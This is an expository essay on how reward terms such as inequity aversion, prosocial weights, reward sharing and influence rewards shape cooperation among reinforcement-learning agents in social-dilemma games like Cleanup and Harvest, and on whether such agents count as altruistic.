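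Here $r_i$ is the player's own payoff and $r_j$ is another player j's payoff. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative differences with 0. So $B_i$ averages, over all the other players, how far i is behind each one who has more, and $A_i$ averages how far i is ahead of each one who has less. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much i minds being behind, called disadvantageous inequity aversion, and $\beta_i$ sets how much i minds being ahead, called advantageous inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, but the evidence is mixed, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge.

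The formula suits games in which everyone chooses once and receives one payoff. In Cleanup, rewards arrive at different moments, and an agent that eats an apple at step 50 is not really richer than one that ate at step 49. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. The trace of agent j at step t is

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

where $r_j^t$ is the extrinsic reward j receives at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ is a further number between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. The subjective reward of agent i is then

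$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

The shortfall $B_i^t$ and the lead $A_i^t$ now compare traces instead of payoffs. The agent gets its own reward once, when it earns it, but is penalized for inequality at every step while the traces differ. It also observes every player's trace. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### What each penalty pays an agent to do

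Take five agents with α = 5 and, for the moment, β = 0. One has been cleaning and has a trace of 2, while the other four have been eating and have traces of 10. The cleaner is 8 behind each of them, so its penalty is

$$\tfrac{5}{4}\times(8+8+8+8) = 40$$

at every step, if we ignore the fading of the traces. Suppose it now hits one of the others with the fining beam. The shot costs it 1, which lowers its trace to 1, and costs the target 50, which lowers that trace to −40. The cleaner is no longer behind the agent it hit, and it is 9 behind the remaining three:

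$$\tfrac{5}{4}\times(9+9+9) = 33.75$$

The agent's subjective reward for that step, including the reward it loses by firing, is −34.75, compared with −40 if it had done nothing. At each later step, its subjective reward is 6.25 higher than it would have been without the shot. If it hits the other three as well, the penalty disappears.

Punishing therefore maximizes this agent's subjective reward, and what the others deserve plays no part in the calculation. The cleaner would gain just as much by fining an agent that had cleaned for 500 steps before eating. It could also cut the penalty to 35 by eating an apple itself, because the penalty falls whenever the gap narrows, whether through the cleaner's gain or another agent's loss.

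Being ahead costs far less. With β = 0.05, an agent that leads four others by 8 loses 0.4 per step, a hundredth of what the cleaner lost. This looks too small to matter, because an apple brings a reward of 1 and adds only 0.05 to the penalty at the step when the agent eats it. But the apple remains in the trace. If the trace keeps 97 percent of its value from one step to the next, the apple adds 0.05 to the penalty, then 0.0485, then 0.047, and the total comes to

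$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.97} \approx 1.67$$

as long as the agent stays ahead of everyone. The apple then costs more than it brings. Discounting the later penalties by 0.99 per step reduces the total to 1.26, which is still more than 1. If the trace keeps only 90 percent per step, however, the undiscounted total is 0.5 and eating remains worthwhile. The same β can remove an agent's reason to eat or leave half of it, depending on how fast the trace fades.

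An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by eating less or by helping the others eat more. Cleaning the river does both.

### Which aversion works in which game

In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead led groups of five agents to collect a large return, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Aversion to being behind had no such effect. This makes sense because an agent that leaves the field to clean falls behind those that stay and eat, so a heavy penalty on being behind makes cleaning even less attractive. The agent can fine the others, but this does not make them clean.

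Aversion to being ahead helped in Cleanup only if most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe agents with this aversion as "quite exploitable", since a co-player without the penalty can stay in the field and eat while they clean.

In Harvest, the pattern reversed. Giving all five agents an aversion to being ahead only slightly improved return, apples eaten and sustainability. Aversion to being behind improved them much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others when they pulled ahead, and the group settled into harvesting at a sustainable rate. The other four agents had no social preferences and presumably held back because they were fined for overeating, so most of the group's restraint was self-interested.

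Hughes and colleagues also call the cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines, which is visible in the gap between the number of apples the agents ate and the return they kept. Each hit destroys the equivalent of 51 apples, so four hits wipe out the benefit of 200 extra apples. The researchers point out that people in laboratory experiments also spend heavily on punishing each other.

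"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" explains the difference between the games by how clear a signal each penalty gives. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead soon learns that cleaning shrinks its lead. In Harvest, being ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor signal of whether the agent has been harvesting sustainably. A fine is a clearer signal because it arrives when and where the agent eats too many apples.

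This account assumes that the fines fall mainly on agents that overeat, which the formula does not guarantee. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why they might. Keeping away from the punisher may itself amount to restraint in Harvest, and punishers have reason not to hit one another because they risk retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but Hughes and colleagues present them as conditions of a theoretical argument and do not report which agents hit which others.

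### An early warning

When a self-interested agent in Harvest picks the last apples in a patch, the loss is spread over hundreds of later steps and mixed up with the effects of everything the other agents do in the meantime. Learning algorithms are bad at working out which action caused a much later reward or loss, a problem called temporal credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues argue that the inequity penalty gets around this problem by acting as an "early warning system". An agent that overeats gets ahead immediately, so the penalty, or a fine from a co-player, is immediate too.

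"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" delayed the intrinsic reward to test how inequity aversion promotes cooperation. With the delay, penalizing agents for being ahead no longer improved the group's return in Cleanup, and penalizing them for being behind no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. The paper concluded that the inequity-aversion term works largely by improving temporal credit assignment.

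The experiment shows that timing is essential, but it is weaker evidence that timing is all that matters. A delayed penalty may reach an agent after the inequality that caused it has gone, so the agent may also learn the wrong thing about inequality. Testing an immediate penalty that does not depend on comparing agents' rewards, such as one for picking apples in sparse areas, would show how much the comparison contributes.

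Hughes and colleagues support the experiment with a simple argument about short-term payoffs. Let a defector earn d in the short run and a cooperator c, with d greater than c, and let x of a defector's N − 1 co-players cooperate. Using the utility function above, a defector with an aversion to being ahead gets

$$d - \frac{\beta\, x\,(d-c)}{N-1}$$

and a cooperator gets c. (The paper's appendix swaps the two letters and writes α for this weight.) The more others cooperate, the more of them a defector is ahead of, and the less it gains by defecting. Cooperating becomes the better choice even in the short run when βx/(N − 1) is greater than 1.

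Since x cannot exceed N − 1, this requires a weight above 1, so a single comparison weighted at 0.05 would never be enough. The accumulated weight of 1.67 from the earlier example would be enough if at least three of an agent's four co-players cooperated. This helps to explain why so many members of the group need the aversion. The model is crude, though. In the trained Cleanup groups, two regular cleaners were enough.

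The same argument may explain why each aversion suited one game. Aversion to being ahead works only if there are already several cooperators, and in Cleanup the first behavior agents learn produces them. Punishment needs defectors, and agents in Harvest learn to defect first.

The researchers wrote the dislike of inequality into the reward, so they did not discover that agents care about fairness. They found that this preference solves one kind of dilemma when nearly every agent has it and another kind when a single agent does, and that it stops working when the penalty comes late. The literature still mixes psychological and technical terms for such additions to the reward. The title of *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), for example, pairs the name of an emotion with "reward shaping", the technical term for adding to a reward so that an agent learns more easily.

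### Giving apples away

In Cleanup, an inequity-averse agent that cleans also gets more apples to eat. Hughes and colleagues built three smaller games that separate the motive to reduce inequity from the motive to get more apples. Two agents are in separate rooms, where they collect apples and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
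| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left agent sends all its uneaten apples to the right room |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | The left agent adds apples on the right and loses none |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | The right agent removes all the uneaten apples on the left |

A self-interested agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the baseline agents behaved accordingly. Agents with an aversion to being ahead pressed significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples. In the latter, pressing could only lower their extrinsic return, and the agent in the other room could not repay them. This is altruism in the plainest sense set out earlier, and a clearer case than any in Cleanup or Harvest.

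In Take apples, agents with an aversion to being behind pressed the button and destroyed the other agent's apples, although this gained them no apples. The formula explains both the gift and the destruction, since each reduces the difference between two traces. An agent that wanted its co-player to do well would have a reason to give apples but no reason to destroy them. An agent that minded inequality as such might do both, but each of these agents was given only half of that attitude.

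The games are modeled on the dictator game, a standard experiment with people in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10 and 50 percent. The experimenter has to infer a person's preference from the gift, whereas these agents' preference was known in advance, and the experiment tested whether they could learn the behavior it rewards.

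### Does the formula describe people?

Hughes and colleagues hoped that their agents would also shed light on human cooperation, and they count the dictator game in the formula's favor. The match is loose. Suppose a person has 10 units and passes on x of them, up to half. The lead over the stranger is then 10 − 2x, and the utility is

$$10 - x - \beta(10 - 2x) = 10(1-\beta) - x(1-2\beta)$$

If β is below 0.5, every unit passed on lowers this number and the person should give nothing. If β is above 0.5, every unit raises it and the person should give exactly half. The formula can explain why some people give and others don't, but it doesn't easily explain why someone would give 20 percent. A penalty that rose more steeply as the lead grew would allow for such gifts.

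Economists have also disagreed, sometimes heatedly, about whether Fehr and Schmidt's data support their theory. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, attacked the arguments and style of two of their papers. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the data did not support Fehr and Schmidt's claims for the theory, and used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study of how the field could raise its standards.

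Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism was unfounded and aimed at a straw man. They defended their calibration of the model, its application to four different games, and their use of a different distribution of preferences in another paper. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) called the critique deeply flawed, and the published version (2010) pointed to a considerable body of experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

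Binmore and Shaked question whether this formula, with weights fitted in one game, predicts what people do in the next. The evidence that Eckel and Gintis emphasize is mostly about whether people dislike unequal outcomes. Many experiments can show that they do without showing that the formula predicts their behavior in a new game.

The dispute does not affect whether the penalty gets a simulated river cleaned, but it does limit what can be concluded about people from the result. The choice of weights limits this too. Hughes and colleagues picked α = 5 and β = 0.05 because these values worked best in their games. The weights also cannot be compared with estimates for people in one-shot games, because the trace penalizes an agent repeatedly for the same apple.

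### Why not reward the group?

One peer reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked whether it would be simpler to train every agent on the group's total reward if the aim is a clean river. The reviewer added that if a designer controls only some of the agents, aversion to being ahead looks like a bad idea because the other agents can exploit it. If the aim is to study how such attitudes evolve, one needs to know what each type of agent earns in a mixed group.

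Hughes and colleagues defend the choice in the paper's appendix. They wanted to find out which individual tendencies lead to cooperation in groups, and using a joint reward would assume the answer. A joint reward also has practical problems: it raises the credit assignment problem, which gets worse as the group grows, and agents adapt too closely to the co-players they trained with. In realistic settings, the total may be unavailable, for instance because rewards are private.

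The defense is convincing on the research question. The point about privacy is less convincing because it also counts against inequity aversion, whose agents need access to every co-player's reward at every step. The Harvest result makes the reviewer's question about evolution pressing. The lone punisher loses reward by shooting, while the whole group benefits from the apples, so agents without the aversion may well earn more than the one that has it.

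### Later tests

Access to others' rewards may also have confounded the original comparison. Inequity-averse agents observed everyone's reward traces, but Hughes and colleagues do not state whether the baseline agents did too. If the baseline agents did not, some of the improvement could have come from the extra information, because seeing who has been eating gives an agent a clue to what is happening outside its own window.

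A recent experiment removes this doubt for Cleanup. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with a newer actor-critic method, proximal policy optimization, and compared it with plain agents that had the same observations. The rewards of others were used only to calculate the penalty. Each figure below is the group's average return per episode over eight runs, with a 95 percent interval.

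| Game | Plain agents | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 agents | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 211 ± 2 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |

In Cleanup, the benefit is clear with three or five agents, and the penalty itself must be responsible, but the benefit disappears with seven. In Commons Harvest, the averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Even if nobody ate an apple, it would take about 38 hits per episode to produce the average loss. The interval is so wide that a few disastrous runs may account for most of that loss, and the game differed from the original in its map, group size and how much the agents could see. Still, the researchers had selected the weights for high group return in separate tuning runs. Punishment that protects the apples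 in one version of the game can evidently lead to heavy losses from mutual punishment in another.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran into the problem that eating an apple can add more penalty than reward. When they put a strong penalty on being ahead in Cleanup, the agents harvested no apples in any of the tuning runs. Five agents with no apples are equal and so incur no penalty, but people who cared about fairness would be unlikely to consider this a success.

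The researchers suspect that the trace is a poor measure of how well off a cleaner is. It counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for both. They tried a variant in which each agent estimates its co-players' rewards from what it sees them do and adds a forecast of what they are about to earn. With this variant, groups of five earned 1,353 in total. The poorest member got about 252, compared with 96 under the original penalty, and each agent did roughly a fifth of the eating and a fifth of the cleaning.

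This is the closest any of these experiments came to a fair division of labor, but it was fragile. When the agents could see only a window of 15 by 15 cells, groups with the forecast earned nothing. Agents that knew their co-players' true rewards earned 573 without the forecast, but they too did badly with it. The agents' desire for equality, if one can call it that, was the same throughout, and only their estimate of who was ahead changed.

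Equal outcomes also don't prove that agents prefer equality. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues included a control agent whose extra reward repeated only its own recent rewards. Groups of these agents earned 302, more than the plain agents. On a measure that combines a high return with an even division, they also scored higher than any group with a social preference.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) changes the preference itself, combining a dislike of inequality with a positive weight on others' rewards and basing both on expected future returns. The paper reports that these agents achieved more reward and more equality than inequity-averse agents did in Cleanup and Harvest.

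Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, question whether equal rewards are the right standard when agents differ. They give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. The partner has been exploited but has the shorter sentence, so the inequity aversion formula penalizes the partner for having an unfair advantage. Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's results so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The exploited partner then scores 0 and the betrayer scores 1.

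Demir and colleagues tried both versions in a game of Harvest with ten agents. Five agents got a reward of 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. With the ordinary penalty, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others, which Demir and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalty for being behind. Stopping can't have been a way of reducing inequality, since an agent that stops eating falls further behind. More likely, the penalty was so large whatever these agents did that they could no longer learn from the small reward for an apple. In the other version, which rescaled results and passed information only between agents in view of one another, both types kept harvesting and zapped each other less.

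## Is an agent altruistic if other agents' rewards are part of its own?

An inequity penalty depends on the difference between agents' rewards, so an agent can reduce it by helping a co-player or by harming one. Other designs reward an agent when a co-player does well, most simply by adding part of the co-player's reward to the agent's own. One could call the resulting agent altruistic, because its training favors helping, or selfish, because helping earns it reward. Both descriptions fit the same formula, so we can't choose between them from the formula alone.

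### A share of the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agent i a weighted sum of its own reward and its partner's:

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

They call an agent selfish at α = 0, fully prosocial at 0.5 and selfless at 1.

Their question was whether such a weight helps agents coordinate in a Stag Hunt. Suppose each player gets 2 if both hunt, 1 for foraging whatever the other does, and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75. At α = 0.5, hunting alone is worth half of −2 plus half of the partner's 1, or −0.5. Foraging while the partner hunts is now worth −0.5 too, because the agent counts its partner's injury. It therefore hunts if

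$$2p - 0.5(1-p) \geq -0.5p + (1-p)$$

which holds once p reaches 0.375. An agent that hunts at lower odds gives its partner more experience of successful hunts, and the partner learns to hunt as well. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising α for either player widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting.

With two players, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. In groups of five, making one agent prosocial helped a great deal when the other four each played only with that agent, but had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

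The weight can also benefit the agent that has it. Since both players earn more when both hunt, a designer who cares only about one agent's extrinsic return may do best to make that agent prosocial. The agent then has a social preference but sacrifices nothing over the long run. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit the same agent, so the same value of α can raise an agent's extrinsic return in one game and lower it in another.

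Wei and colleagues, whose agents combined altruism with a dislike of inequality, used a formula that contains the weighted sum as a special case:

$$u = \left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much inequality matters. With equal weights and rewards of 10 and 2, the utility is 6 at ρ = 1, about 3.3 at ρ = −1, and close to 2 when ρ is very negative. An agent with a low ρ gains most by helping whoever has less. According to Wei and colleagues, the weight on others' rewards led agents to contribute to the public good, and the dislike of inequality made those contributions mutual.

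### How much sharing makes cooperation pay?

The same arithmetic can describe a contract between self-interested agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let n agents agree that each will keep a fraction s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

For two players, this is Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula with α = 1 − s. They describe an agent that cares about its partner, while Willis and colleagues describe a rational agent that receives payments and state that their solution is not based on altruism. In practice, a contract needs both parties, while a designer can make just one agent prosocial. But if both players have the same weight, the learning algorithm receives the same numbers under either description, so there is no reason to expect different policies.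 The formula alone therefore can't show that an agent is prosocial.

Willis and colleagues used the contract to measure how hard it is to cooperate in a given game. A game's self-interest level, s*, is the largest fraction agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting gains a player 1 and costs its partner 3. The player keeps s of the gain but loses its share of what the partner would have had, so the two balance when

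$$s \times 1 = (1-s)\times 3$$

which gives s* = 3/4. If each player passes on slightly more than a quarter of its reward, cooperation is rational. For Chicken and Stag Hunt the level is 2/3.

Larger groups usually have to share more of their rewards to give each player a reason to cooperate. If a common fund doubles the money players put in and splits the total equally, each of four players can keep up to half of its reward, but each of ten can keep only a fifth. Agents can also keep more if they choose well whom to share with. In a three-player game where each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle, agents that share equally with everyone can keep 3/5 of their rewards. If each shares only with the player that helps it, they can keep 3/4.

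For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents. They began with selfish agents and reduced s in stages to find the largest value at which the group performed about as well as it could. With seven agents, the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent's own apple is worth two and a half times as much to it as a co-player's, and at 0.25, twice as much. In Commons Harvest, lowering s from 0.33 to 0.29 raised the group's average return from 295 to 540.

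These figures depend on the training as well as the game. When the researchers started from agents that had only played alone, groups that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The researchers chose selfish starting points to check that agents could escape a bad equilibrium.

The method also showed that Externality Mushrooms is not a true social dilemma. In this game, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2 divided among all five agents. The designers meant eating green mushrooms to represent prosocial behavior. Willis and colleagues found that sharing rewards did not improve the group's results, because an agent with no regard for others already does best by eating green. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green ones later benefits when its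 co-players eat the new ones. Agents trained in the full group from the start did not learn to do this because the benefit came so much later, but agents trained in gradually growing groups did.

In a recording from Clean Up, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode after selfish training, left when apples appeared and returned only when the apples had run out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and ate no apples. At s = 0.25, groups earned 4,613 on average. In a group with that total, an agent that ate nothing would receive an eighth, about 577, and the other six would get about 673 each if they harvested equally.

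### A target ratio

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, then

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad\qquad U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta|$$

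At a target of 0°, which the researchers call "individualistic", the agent loses least when it has all the reward. At 45° ("prosocial"), it loses least when rewards are equal, and at 90° ("altruistic"), it loses least when the others have all the reward.

Agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which a patch permanently stops growing apples once an agent eats its last one. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others their targets varied.

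| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of altruists earned far more than the selfish ones, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest supported them by cleaning or holding back. McKee and colleagues suggest that the agents had to break a tie, since not everyone can give everything to everyone else, and that a few therefore specialized in "shouldering the 'burden' of being selfish". An observer would probably have called those few free-riders and the others altruists, although they all had the same reward function.

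The formula is a poor match for altruism. The angle depends only on a ratio, so if an agent earns 0, the angle is 90° whether the others earn 1 each or 100 each. The penalty therefore gives an "altruistic" agent no reason to prefer 100, but it does give the agent a reason to earn less itself, which is closer to self-denial than to generosity. The 45° target has a similar flaw, because a group can meet it when everyone earns equally little. This may partly explain why the 45° populations did so badly in Cleanup.

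The comparison also favors the altruists somewhat. McKee and colleagues chose the weight w for each game by testing which value gave populations of 90° agents the highest return, then used that value for all agents. Comparing agents within a single population avoids this problem. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets left more last apples uneaten, kept farther from other harvesters and cleaned more waste. They also set off for the river while there were still apples in view, whereas a short-sighted cleaner would wait until the orchard was empty. The target therefore changed how agents behaved, though "altruistic" is a loose name for it.

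### Breeding a regard for others

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how much others' rewards should count. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, left the choice to selection. Each agent's subjective reward was its extrinsic reward plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network:

$$r_i = r_i^{E} + v_1\,[\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{f}_i + b_1]_+ + v_2\,[\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{f}_i + b_2]_+$$

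The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains a fading total of every agent's recent rewards. The network combines these totals in two ways, each with its own weights **w** and constant b. As in the inequity formula, the brackets replace negative results with 0, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ determine how much each combination adds to or subtracts from the agent's reward. The weights, constants, $v_1$ and $v_2$ change by random mutation, and the networks that score best get copied. The policies learn by ordinary reinforcement learning from the reward the network produces.

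Wang and colleagues compared several ways of assigning reward networks and choosing who plays together. "Matched" below means that agents with higher recent cooperation played with one another.

| Reward networks | Groups | Networks selected on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Matched | – | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own return | No improvement in Cleanup, some in Harvest |
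| One per agent | Matched | The agent's own return | Very high |
| One for all five | Random | The group's return | About as high |

All returns here are extrinsic, so a reward network can't raise its own score just by paying out more intrinsic reward.

To see why the basis of selection matters, suppose one agent's reward network leads it to clean, so that it loses 10 apples and each of the other four agents gains 25. If each agent has its own network and selection is based on individual return, the cleaner's network scores lower than the other four and leaves fewer copies. The cleaning is altruistic in the biological sense, and selection removes it. Matching protects the cleaner's network by grouping the cleaner with other agents that clean. If all five agents share one network that is scored on the group's return, the same cleaning raises its score by 90 and the network leaves more copies.

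Regard for others therefore spreads in a shared reward network because it raises the network's own fitness, which means the network is not altruistic in the biological sense. For the policies, however, selection still depended on their own agents' returns. A policy that cleans while others eat is at a disadvantage, although the shared reward network keeps training policies to clean. So whether this experiment produced altruism depends on whether the question is about the reward network or the policy.

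The winning scheme gave the group a common network and selected on the group's return. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately, for example by selecting individual networks on group return, so the experiment can't show whether both were necessary.

In the networks that evolved in Cleanup, $v_2$ was near zero, and the researchers concluded that agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, $v_1$ and $v_2$ were both large and had opposite signs, which they took to mean that agents needed a more complex preference to prevent overharvesting.

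### Helping without seeing others' rewards

The agents in these experiments learn from other agents' actual rewards, which are rarely available outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues (2026) replaced them with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to a co-player's observations and actions to estimate what it would itself have earned in the co-player's place. In the simplest version, the agent's subjective reward rises with the average of these estimates over all co-players.

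In Escape Room, one of the games, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull at the same step, a door opens and each agent at the door earns 10. The best possible group total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Agents without a social preference never learned to pull the lever. The best of the agents with estimates of others' rewards reached 17, as did agents with access to the true rewards. But the same agents took the loss from pulling the lever in every episode. Adding a record of who had gained in earlier episodes spread the loss among agents, though the group then earned only about a quarter of the maximum.

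The division of labor was similarly lopsided in Clean Up. When agents learned from their co-players' true rewards and cared only about the average, the group earned 1,530, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to mind who does the work. When Mohamed and colleagues instead used estimates to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced, the poorest agent got 83.

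Estimates of other agents' rewards work best when all agents value the same things. In another test, two of the five agents got a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1, a difference that co-players could not learn from their own experience. Agents that used estimates did not leave more apples for those two, but neither did agents that knew the true rewards.

A prosocial motive requires something inside the agent to track how another is doing, and this design comes closer to that than the others. Mohamed and colleagues compare it to empathy, which psychologists divide into judging how someone is doing and being moved to help. However, the agents use the estimates only during training. Afterwards, each policy acts on its own observation and need not use any judgment about the others.

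Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without any measure of others' welfare. They rewarded an agent for changing what others do. At each step, the influence reward of agent k is

$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of agent j's next actions given what k actually did. The second gives them averaged over the things k might have done instead. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. Suppose j would turn left half the time on average. The influence reward is about 0.37 whether k's action raises that to 90 percent or lowers it to 10 percent. The formula does not include whether turning left is good for j.

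Agents with this reward nonetheless earned significantly more as a group in Cleanup and Harvest than agents that could see one another's actions but got no reward for influence. In one Cleanup recording, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so a co-player could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the co-player's view. The influencer would have received just as much reward for influence from a misleading signal that affected the co-player equally strongly, although an observer could easily take its behavior for helpful signaling.

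Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this is less likely when agents influence one another only through messages, because the listener chooses its actions to increase its own extrinsic reward and can ignore a message that doesn't help. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the message-sending part of the network on the influence reward alone. If the argument is right, the listener's self-interest makes the messages useful, and the sender doesn't need to care about the listener.

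An agent can also be trained to keep another agent's options open. Researchers call an agent's capacity to affect its future its empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that behavior can be egoistic or altruistic depending on whose empowerment an agent maximizes, a choice that the influence reward does not offer. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper on a related quantity, the choice available to another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways:

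- discrete choice, the number of states the leader could be in after n steps;
- entropic choice, the entropy of those states, which is higher when the leader could end up in many states with similar probability;
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action, $-\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid s)\log \pi_L(a\mid s)$.

The reasoning is that most goals are easier to reach with more options, so a helper can be useful without knowing what the leader wants. In one grid world, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, letting the leader through to its apple. In a foraging game where collecting each apple took two agents, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because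 the leader's options provide a training signal at every step, while captures are comparatively rare.

A helper can increase the leader's measured choice without benefiting the leader. When the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end passage, helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. The passage offered few options, so keeping the leader out increased its measured choice but also kept it from the apple. Immediate choice, which is measured by the entropy of the leader's next move, has a related weakness. The entropy is 1.61 if the leader is equally likely to make any of five moves, and 0 if it is certain to step toward an apple. A helper trained on this measure therefore gets more reward when the leader is undecided than when it is about to reach its goal.

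The helpers in the grid world and the foraging game got no extrinsic reward, so they gave up none by helping. Their behavior was therefore not altruistic in the plain behavioral sense, although the paper calls it that. They also did not have a social preference in the strict sense, because the leader's reward was not part of their own.

### Is an agent selfish if helping earns it reward?

The full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues recorded is a good test case for the rival answers. It ate no apples, and all of its positive reward came from apples its co-players ate.

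An agent's "own reward" can mean either the number that its training increases or a reward for something that benefits the agent. Any agent trained by reinforcement learning has its own reward in the first sense, even if a designer removes the agent's own apples from the formula and trains it only on what others eat. Some would say that the cleaner must be selfish because it maximizes its own reward, just as a salesperson on commission profits from serving customers. In the first sense of "own reward", this argument would also make the agent trained only on what others eat selfish, along with one that strips the field bare, so calling the cleaner selfish wouldn't distinguish it from any other agent.

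The philosopher Michael Slote gave a more substantial argument in *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism* (1964). Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own good. Slote argued that it might follow from the behaviorist theory of learning, if that theory were true. On the behaviorist account, people begin with a few selfish drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all their other motives because acting on them has helped satisfy those drives. A benevolent motive would still depend on the selfish drives, and would fade if acting on it stopped helping to satisfy them.

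The cleaner would probably count as an egoist under Slote's test. If the researchers ended the reward exchange and continued training, it would most likely go back to eating apples, since agents without the exchange cleaned only part of the time. But it would also gradually stop eating apples if they no longer brought reward. The test shows that training can undo whatever it has taught, whether the behavior is selfish or unselfish.

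Slote's argument also depends on the basic rewards being selfish, which was plausible for hunger and thirst. In an agent that uses Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, a partner's reward is as basic as the agent's own, and training did not derive one from the other. The cleaner's share could also be described as compensation under a contract, but the number is the same. Reinforcement theory therefore supports egoism about these agents only if one has already decided to describe the reward as selfish.

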